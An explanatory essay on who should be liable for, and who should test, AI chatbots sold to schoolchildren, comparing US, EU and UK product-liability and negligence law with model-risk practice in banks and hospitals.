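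In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed Mobley v. Workday to continue on the theory that Workday was an agent of employers, because they had allegedly delegated to Workday the task of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. The court distinguished this from selling a spreadsheet that employers use to sort applicants by their own criteria. In May 2025 it let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. The court did not find in either ruling that the software had discriminated.

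If the ten-person company sold its grading version in the US, and a school relied on it to decide who joined the advanced class, a pupil could try the same argument against the company. Mobley's case concerns employment law, so the argument might not carry over to schools. It would fit the company better than the model developer, because no school has asked the developer to select pupils.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 after his suicide. The companies' roles are not in dispute, because OpenAI both trained the model and runs ChatGPT. If the parents prove that the product was unsafe for him, OpenAI cannot blame another firm's tests or system prompt.

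### What a careful company would have tested

An old case about a car wheel closely resembles the problem of testing a bought-in model. Buick sold a car with a wheel made by another company. The wheel's wooden spokes collapsed, and the car's owner, Donald MacPherson, was hurt. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held that Buick owed him a duty of care even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Buying the wheel from a reputable supplier did not excuse Buick from putting the parts through "ordinary and simple tests" before it sold the finished car.

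Negligence law in the UK and Ireland works similarly. A company owes a duty of care to people it can reasonably foresee injuring through carelessness. The study helper's maker chose its pupils' ages and languages, so it could hardly argue that it didn't foresee them using the product. It would have a better argument about a 7-year-old who borrowed a sister's account, though that is also easy to imagine.

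The pupil must then prove that the company fell below the standard of a reasonable one. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Writing and reading 9,000 test messages would cost the company about £11,250. If a court would value a serious injury at £1 million, the tests are worth their cost once they reduce the chance of such an injury by more than about 1.1 percentage points. Judges rarely do the sum, and British courts use no formula, but they too weigh the gravity of the risk against the cost of avoiding it. A company that couldn't afford all 9,000 messages would still struggle to justify sending none about self-harm.

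Published guidance would also count. A claimant could use the Department for Education's standards, for example, to show what careful suppliers do.

Causation is often harder to prove. A company that ran no tests is liable for the omission only if proper tests would probably have prevented the harm, and that depends on how common the fault was. Suppose the helper gives dangerous answers to 5% of Urdu messages about dieting. A test with 100 such messages has a 99.4% chance of exposing the fault. If the failure rate is 0.1%, the chance is only 9.5%, and the company can plausibly argue that a reasonable test would have missed it. Civil courts generally decide whether something is more likely than not, and a test needs 69 messages to have an even chance of finding a fault that appears in 1% of answers. The claimant would then have to show that the company would have acted on what it found.

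These numbers favour claimants in the incidents outsiders have exposed so far. The Tessa chatbot gave dieting advice in reply to an obvious opening question, so almost any test of its new feature would have revealed the problem.

A developer can be negligent too, particularly if it knows of a danger and doesn't disclose it. Its best defence is often a clear warning to its customers, because American courts sometimes accept that a supplier has done enough by warning a knowledgeable business customer. For example, OpenAI advises against using Whisper in high-risk domains, which would help its defence if a patient sued over a sentence that Whisper had invented in a medical record. A customer that ignored this advice would find it harder to defend itself.

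### Why a developer might keep its distance

The American rule on component makers can discourage developers from helping customers make their products safer. A developer that sells standard access through an API and never sees the product can argue that it took no part in the integration. If it helps a customer write a child-safety prompt or fine-tune the model for 12-year-olds, it gives a claimant evidence that it did. The Florida court's order suggests that this risk is modest. It cites an earlier case in which a company's joint design of car seats with the carmaker Saturn did not amount to substantial participation. But a cautious lawyer at a large developer might still advise against helping.

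The rule also leaves a gap when neither part is defective on its own. For example, an agreeable model with an encouraging system prompt might praise a pupil's plan to skip meals. The developer could fairly reply that its model needed different instructions. Unless the developer had helped design the product, the pupil could probably recover damages only from the ten-person company.

American manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that someone substantially altered the product after they sold it, at least if they could not have foreseen the change. Fine-tuning could well count as such an alteration, but a developer that advertises it as a feature can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

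### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's losses. It determines which company ends up paying, but a pupil who never signed the contract can still sue either of them.

Suppose an English court awards a pupil £500,000 and holds both the developer and the ten-person company liable for the whole sum. The pupil can collect all of it from the developer. A clause in its contract may let the developer recover the money from the smaller company, but if that company has only £50,000, the developer loses the other £450,000. Courts also tend to read such clauses narrowly when a company wants someone else to pay for its own carelessness.

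If the pupil collects from the ten-person company or its insurer instead, the company might ask the developer to contribute. The developer would cite the contractual limit on its liability, £18,000 in the earlier example. The company could then bear more than 96% of the cost of a fault in a model it was never able to inspect.

The company's terms of service give it little protection against claims by families. In the UK, a business cannot use its terms to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

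### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) settles several questions that the American cases left open. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, whether it comes on a device or through the cloud. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove that anyone was careless.

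A provider of an AI system under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer, so the ten-person company would be liable for a defective study helper. The model's developer would be liable as the maker of a component if a defect in its model made the helper defective. If both are liable, the pupil can claim the full amount from either, and no contract can limit the pupil's rights. The developer is not liable if the defect is due to the helper's design or to the company's instructions.

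| What goes wrong | Developer's position under the US rule | Developer's position under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The model recommends crash diets in Urdu whatever the system prompt | Exposed, because the component itself is arguably defective | Liable with the company |
| An agreeable model and an encouraging prompt combine badly | Protected unless it substantially took part in the design | Probably protected, because the defect lies in the product's design |
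| The company's own fine-tuning removes the model's refusals | Probably protected, unless the change was foreseeable | Probably protected, because the defect arose later |

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the specific needs of the group it is intended for. A reply that would be safe enough for an adult can therefore be a defect in a product for 11-year-olds. An average pass rate on tests in English would be a weak defense against a claim from a child who speaks another language that the company had advertised.

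Manufacturers also remain responsible for what they control after the sale, including software updates. If the company connects the helper to whichever version of the model is newest, it has arguably consented to every update and could be liable for a fault the developer introduces in one. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and makes it available to others becomes its manufacturer. A school that rewrote the helper's instructions and offered the result to other schools might count as a manufacturer, though it could still avoid liability for a defect in a part it had not changed.

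The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the company built the helper on such a model, a pupil could sue the company but not the volunteers who released the weights.

The directive also covers only some kinds of loss. A pupil could claim for physical injury or medically recognised harm to mental health, but not for discrimination or a lost university place alone. These limits do not match the testing duties in the AI Act. From December 2027, the Act will require tests for the version of the helper that grades, but that version's most likely harm is an unfair mark, which the directive does not cover. The Act does not require anyone to test the version that only explains, even though it could contribute to an eating disorder, which the directive does cover.

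No ruling has yet settled whether a chatbot that gives dangerous advice is also a defective product under EU law. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and not part of the printed newspaper. The new directive likewise excludes information as such, and a chatbot's maker will probably argue that a dangerous reply is only information. The better view is that software that generates dangerous replies is malfunctioning, like a satnav that directs drivers into a river.

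Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state. The old rules still apply to products marketed before the cut-off, so the outcome of a case could depend on when a family's version of the study helper went on sale.

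A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of a duty, such as the AI Act's testing rules, caused what the AI system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product rules, including those over discrimination, therefore still depend on each country's law.

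### Britain's tangible products

The UK's strict liability rules are older and narrower. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers "goods" and electricity, and software that a customer downloads or uses online is probably neither. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which lets ministers update product safety rules, defines a product as a tangible item. Both Acts would cover a teddy bear with a built-in chatbot, but probably not the same chatbot on a phone. The Law Commission began reviewing the 1987 Act in 2025, partly because of software and AI.

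A pupil in Leeds would therefore usually have to prove negligence, while one in Cork could rely on strict liability once Irish law had implemented the directive. Parents who subscribe at home could also rely on the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires digital content that a business sells to a consumer to be of satisfactory quality, including safety. They would not have to prove carelessness. But the contract is with the parent, and a child who uses the helper at school has no such contract.

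### Is a missing test proof of a defect?

Under the EU directive, a lack of testing can make a case easier to prove, but it is not itself a defect. A product may be safe without being tested, or may harm a child despite passing thousands of tests.

A court must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a company that skipped the required tests could face this presumption if those tests were meant to prevent the harm, though it could try to rebut it. Those rules don't require tests for a helper that only explains homework, so skipping them would not trigger the presumption.

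A court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The duty covers evidence that the company has, so a company that found a fault in testing and launched anyway must disclose the results, while one that never tested has none to disclose. This seems to favour companies that don't test, but the advantage is limited because the claimant can test the product independently, as consumer groups did with the toys, and the company would have no results of its own to offer in reply. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely.

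A company's own ignorance is also weak support for the defence that science could not yet have discovered the defect, because that defence depends on the general state of knowledge. Researchers have published tests that expose unsafe answers in Hausa, Telugu and Swahili, so a manufacturer would find it hard to argue in 2027 that nobody could have found the same fault in Urdu.

By the time a case reaches court, the developer may have retired the version of the model that answered the child, and then neither side can repeat the conversation. A company that kept its test messages, the answers and the name of the version could still show how its product behaved at the time.

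## Which company should carry the duty to test?

Both companies should test, but for different faults. The model developer can find the faults that would appear in any product with the least effort. Only the downstream deployer can find those that depend on its own system prompt, filters and users. Current laws place most existing testing duties on the deployer, though there may be none for a private homework chatbot. Some people would leave all the testing to the deployer, and others would give it all to the developer.

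### The company that chose the users

The ten-person company chose its users, their languages and the study helper's tone, and it can decide not to launch. The developer made none of these decisions. If the company must pay for testing, it has to consider that cost when it decides whom to serve.

A duty on the company could also put pressure on developers. A firm that must test in Urdu has a reason to compare several models in Urdu before it buys one, and the developer of the worst model loses a sale. Teichmann describes a similar pattern in American practice, where employers and banks that use AI carry most of the legal responsibility and press their suppliers for bias audits, documentation and indemnities. A large bank can negotiate for these, but a firm with ten employees normally gets the supplier's standard contract.

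The main weakness of this position is that the company that finds a fault often can't repair it. Suppose the helper tells Urdu-speaking pupils that skipping meals is healthy. The company can add a filter, rewrite its prompt or switch models, but it can't retrain a model it uses through an API. Every other product built on that model keeps the fault until the company that makes the product finds it.

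### The company that can repair the model

The developer could repair the model once and improve every product that uses the current version. It has the training data, the engineers and the computing power, and it can test a new version before any customer receives it. Teichmann gives the example of a model that repeats personal data from its training set. The developer can detect this and reduce it through training, while a customer can do little more than filter the model's output.

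The toy tests provide some evidence for this view. PIRG found the same weakness in long conversations with toys from different makers, so a better model might have helped several toymakers at once, though public accounts don't show which model each toy used.

A model developer can't test products that its customers haven't built yet. Khoo and colleagues found that adding even one sentence to a system prompt can change how often a model refuses. A developer with 10,000 customers may have 10,000 different prompts to test, and many of them will change every month.

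A developer that carried the whole duty could also avoid it easily by forbidding products for users who are difficult to test for. Google already bars products for under-18s from its Gemini API, though not necessarily for this reason. If every developer did the same, nobody could lawfully build the study helper, and pupils might turn to general assistants designed for adults. Teichmann adds that firms further down the chain might use AI recklessly if they could say that "it was certified by the provider".

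### Four principles for dividing the work

Teichmann, writing in the law journal *SCRIPTed*, proposes dividing the duties among the foundation model provider, the fine-tuner, the integrator and the deployer. The ten-person company is the study helper's integrator and would also be a fine-tuner if it trained the model on its own lessons. The school is the deployer.

Four principles then determine what each should do:

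- **Control.** The more a firm controls how the AI works, the more it should do to prevent harm. If a developer publishes its model's weights, more of the burden moves to whoever builds on them.
- **Foreseeability.** Each firm should look for the harms it can reasonably anticipate. A developer can anticipate that a language model might produce toxic text, and a hospital can anticipate that busy doctors might trust a diagnostic tool too much.
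- **Benefit.** Those who profit should pay, as polluters do. A bank that saves money by automating credit scores should spend some of the savings on checking them.
- **Capability.** Duties should match skills and resources. A small firm that fine-tunes a model for a narrow use can't be expected to rebuild it, but can document its limits and test that use.

For accuracy, this means the developer trains a reliable model and discloses its known limits, the integrator checks it for the particular application, and the deployer watches how it performs. Teichmann concludes that nobody has to do more than they can.

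That seems too optimistic, because the principles can point to different firms. Foreseeability suggests that the ten-person company should test in Urdu, since it advertises the language. Capability suggests that the developer should, unless the company knows some Urdu-speaking teachers. Benefit suggests that both should, and Teichmann doesn't say how to weigh the principles against each other. The principles also come partly from the AI Act, so their fit with the Act is weak evidence that it divides the work well.

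For doubtful cases, Teichmann proposes asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and can deal with it. This works well for deciding who should repair a known fault, but less well for deciding who should look for an unknown one, because nobody can tell whether the fault lies in the model or the prompt until somebody tests the product.

### The least-cost avoider

Economics can help break some of these ties. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The law should therefore generally put the loss on the "least-cost avoider", whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. If a developer could prevent an injury with a £100 test and its customer would have to spend £1,000 to prevent it, the developer should carry the duty.

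The law's choice of who must test matters most when the parties can't easily bargain. If the developer and the ten-person company could negotiate every test at no cost, they would assign each one to whichever of them could do it more cheaply, whatever the law required. In practice, the company accepts the developer's standard terms, and the pupil who might be hurt is not a party to the contract.

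Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the idea in 1972 by asking which party was better placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and then to act on that comparison. This version suits AI better, because a firm that could test cheaply may not know that there is anything to test. A developer could easily afford to test 3,000 prompts in Urdu, but it has little reason to write prompts about school fractions until a company sells a tutor to Urdu-speaking children.

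Applied to the study helper, the idea gives a fairly clear division:

| What needs testing | Who should test it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing plainly dangerous requests in Polish and Urdu | Developer | Nearly every product needs this |
| A new version of the model against the old one | Developer, before release | Customers may get no warning |
| Explaining fractions in Urdu | Developer for basic ability, company for its syllabus | The language is common to many products, but the lessons are not |
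| Long conversations with a lonely 13-year-old | Both | The model may drift, and an encouraging prompt may make it worse |
| The system prompt, documents and filters together | Company | Only the company has the complete product |
| Whether teachers act on an alert | School | The developer and the company can't see what happens in class |

The developer's tests would let the company rule out bad models early and concentrate on testing what it had added. The company would still need its own tests, even where they overlap with the developer's.

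### A hundred Urdu tutors

A fair objection to placing the duty on downstream deployers is that thousands of firms would repeat the same work. At the rates used earlier for the study helper, 3,000 prompts in one language cost £2,500 to write, and the answers cost £1,250 to read. If 100 companies sold tutors in Urdu and each wrote its own prompts, they would spend £375,000 in total. If one organisation wrote the prompts and each company ran them through its own product and read the answers, the total would be £127,500.

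About two-thirds of the expense is therefore avoidable duplication. The rest is unavoidable because each product gives different answers, and somebody has to read them. The actual saving would be less than two-thirds, since a chemistry tutor for 15-year-olds and a reading tutor for 7-year-olds need some different prompts.

Small firms may also struggle to afford testing. A law could reasonably let the ten-person company run smaller tests for minor faults, but it should not let the company skip tests for the most serious ones, because a dangerous reply from a small firm hurts a child just as much. Testing only for replies that encourage self-harm or extreme dieting, with 300 prompts for each language and age band, would cost about £2,250, and a company that can't afford that should not be selling a chatbot to 11-year-olds.

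Some companies might drop a language instead of testing their product in it. Suppose 30 Urdu-speaking families subscribe at £60 a year, bringing in £1,800. Testing in Urdu would cost £3,750 in the first year, so the company would save money by removing Urdu from its website. With shared prompts, the cost would fall to £1,250, and keeping Urdu could make sense.

Even if the company removed Urdu from its website, the model would still answer in Urdu, and pupils could keep using it without any test in their language. To prevent this, the duty to test would have to cover the languages a company can see its pupils using as well as those it advertises. The company could still block Urdu, which would protect those pupils from bad answers by denying them the product. No testing rule can prevent that, but cheaper tests make blocking less attractive.

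Product testing may also let the developers of the underlying models do less testing themselves. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their method may inadvertently shift the burden of evaluation away from developers, though they intend such tests to add to developers' own rigorous ones. That intention won't prevent the shift if only customers have a duty to test. The developer could publish a general warning, leave each customer to discover the details, and repair only the faults that make the news.

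A better rule would require developers to publish their test results by language and age group, disclose where they ran no tests, and respond when customers report faults. Many of the model cards that Chae and colleagues studied are too vague for a customer to tell which tests it would be repeating.

### How banks check models they did not build

Banks have faced the same problem for years, because they buy models that predict which borrowers will default or which payments are fraudulent. In April 2026 the three main American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) starts from the view that "a similar model at two different banking organizations may present different risks". A supplier's own tests therefore can't establish what risks a model presents at every bank that uses it.

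Under the guidance, validating a supplier's model is an important part of managing risk, even if the supplier withholds the code and data. The bank's own staff or outside experts can do the validation. They should understand the model's design and performance, then keep comparing its predictions with what happens. If the bank has customised the model, they should also evaluate the changes. Whoever challenges a model needs enough expertise and independence to judge it, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

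The guidance describes re-evaluation well, but it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it. It also excludes generative AI, so it covers a large bank's model for predicting defaults but not its customer-service chatbot. American Banker published the complaint that this leaves bankers to work out many of the problems of AI for themselves.

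The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. By June, regulators had begun to raise the subject in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and for agents. It suggests that stronger controls should follow from worse potential consequences, whatever the technology. A simple program that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. But the framework creates no enforceable standards for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's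 name for AI.)

British rules are firmer about who is responsible. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) since 17 May 2024. The principles cover models a bank buys in as well as its own. The consultancy Grant Thornton stresses that responsibility stays with the bank, not the supplier. However, they apply only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models, which leaves out many smaller banks.

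Supervisors keep most of their findings about individual banks confidential, so it is hard to know how well either system works. The American regulators kept the principle of local validation after 15 years, which suggests they still find it useful, but they made the guidance less demanding. In the UK, the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports meetings with 21 firms about applying the principles to AI. QA Financial, drawing on separate discussions, reports that existing methods may not be sustainable as AI spreads through the industry.

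Banks can also measure their models' mistakes, because they eventually learn whether borrowers repaid their loans. The ten-person company that makes the study helper may never learn that a pupil followed bad advice about food. It therefore has to rely more on tests before launch, although it has far less money for them than a bank with $30 billion.

### What happened when hospitals checked

Hospitals offer better evidence, partly because researchers publish what they find. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a model that the medical records company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. The model was meant to warn staff when a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the Michigan patients who developed sepsis. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83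 that Epic had reported.

One hospital's check found a problem that the supplier's figures had not shown. The researchers published their results, so other hospitals could learn from them. A private check would have protected only Michigan's patients. Epic disputed the findings but overhauled the model the following year.

Many hospitals buy their models much as the ten-person company does. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 80% of hospitals used models from the supplier of their electronic records. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses national surveys of how hospitals use and check such models. These are predictive models rather than chatbots, and estimate, for example, a patient's risk of returning to hospital. The share of hospitals using them rose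 from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024.

| Hospitals using predictive models | Checked accuracy | Checked bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, using the hospital's own data | 61% | 44% |
| 2024, any evaluation | 82% | 74% |

The 2023 figures come from a study reported by MedTech Dive, and the 2024 figures from Healthcare Dive. The change between them may not be a real improvement, because a check on any data is easier than a check on the hospital's own patients. Both sets of figures are also self-reported, so a hospital that spent an afternoon on its evaluation could give the same answer as one that spent six months. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) notes that the depth of these evaluations varies.

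The law probably explains only part of why hospitals test AI tools. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination from these tools, but the rule did not prescribe an accuracy test. Hospitals also have professional reasons to check, and the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that local evaluation is considered essential for safety.

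Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive models, compared with 86% of those in a larger system. Larger, urban and system-affiliated hospitals were also more likely to report local checks. Belonging to a system may help because hospitals can share the specialists who run the tests, whereas a small education company usually has no such group to join.

### Sharing the tests

Singapore's government has built something similar for its own chatbots. Goh and colleagues describe Litmus, a central testing service, and Sentinel, which supplies safeguards that teams can add to their products. Teams can still test and add safeguards themselves, but with the central services they don't have to set up their own tools or keep the tests current. This arrangement is easier for a government than for an industry because the teams all work for the same employer and don't compete for customers.

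Companies can use free software, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute and Moonshot from the AI Verify Foundation, to send prompts to a product automatically and record the answers. The study helper's maker would still have to find people who know how an Urdu-speaking 12-year-old writes.

A public body could pay those people once. At £2,500 per language, 3,000 prompts in 20 languages would cost £50,000, plus regular updates. Teichmann's benefit principle suggests that model developers should pay, because they earn money from all the products that would use the prompts. Public testers have not yet met this need for the study helper. The international network's exercise covered ten languages, but not Polish or Urdu.

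Teichmann proposes several other ways to help small firms. Independent certifiers could check a model once, so that each customer had fewer tests to repeat, and developers could post their model cards and risk analyses on a single website. Standard contract terms could require a developer to tell customers about newly discovered risks, much as a carmaker recalls a faulty part. This might help the ten-person company most. If another firm found that the model gave dangerous advice in Urdu, the company would hear about the problem before one of its own pupils received such advice.

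Certification needs clear limits. A certificate might show that a model refused dangerous requests in Polish on a certain date. If the company could use it as proof that the study helper was safe, even though the study helper runs on a different prompt and a later version of the model, the certificate would encourage the carelessness that worries Teichmann.

Shared prompts have a similar problem if everyone can read them. Goh and colleagues warn that models may have seen public tests during training, so a good score may only show that a model has learned the answers. The public body could publish some prompts for companies to practise on and keep the rest secret. A company would then connect its product to the body's system and receive a report of its failures by subject, without seeing the exact prompts.

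If every company uses the same test, even a secret one, they can all miss the same problem. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve warns banks that one error can affect several models at once if they rely on common assumptions or data. If none of the Urdu prompts are typed in Latin letters, 100 tutors could pass the test and still fail a pupil who types that way. Each company should therefore add prompts based on what its own pupils write, and send the useful ones back to the shared collection with any personal details removed.
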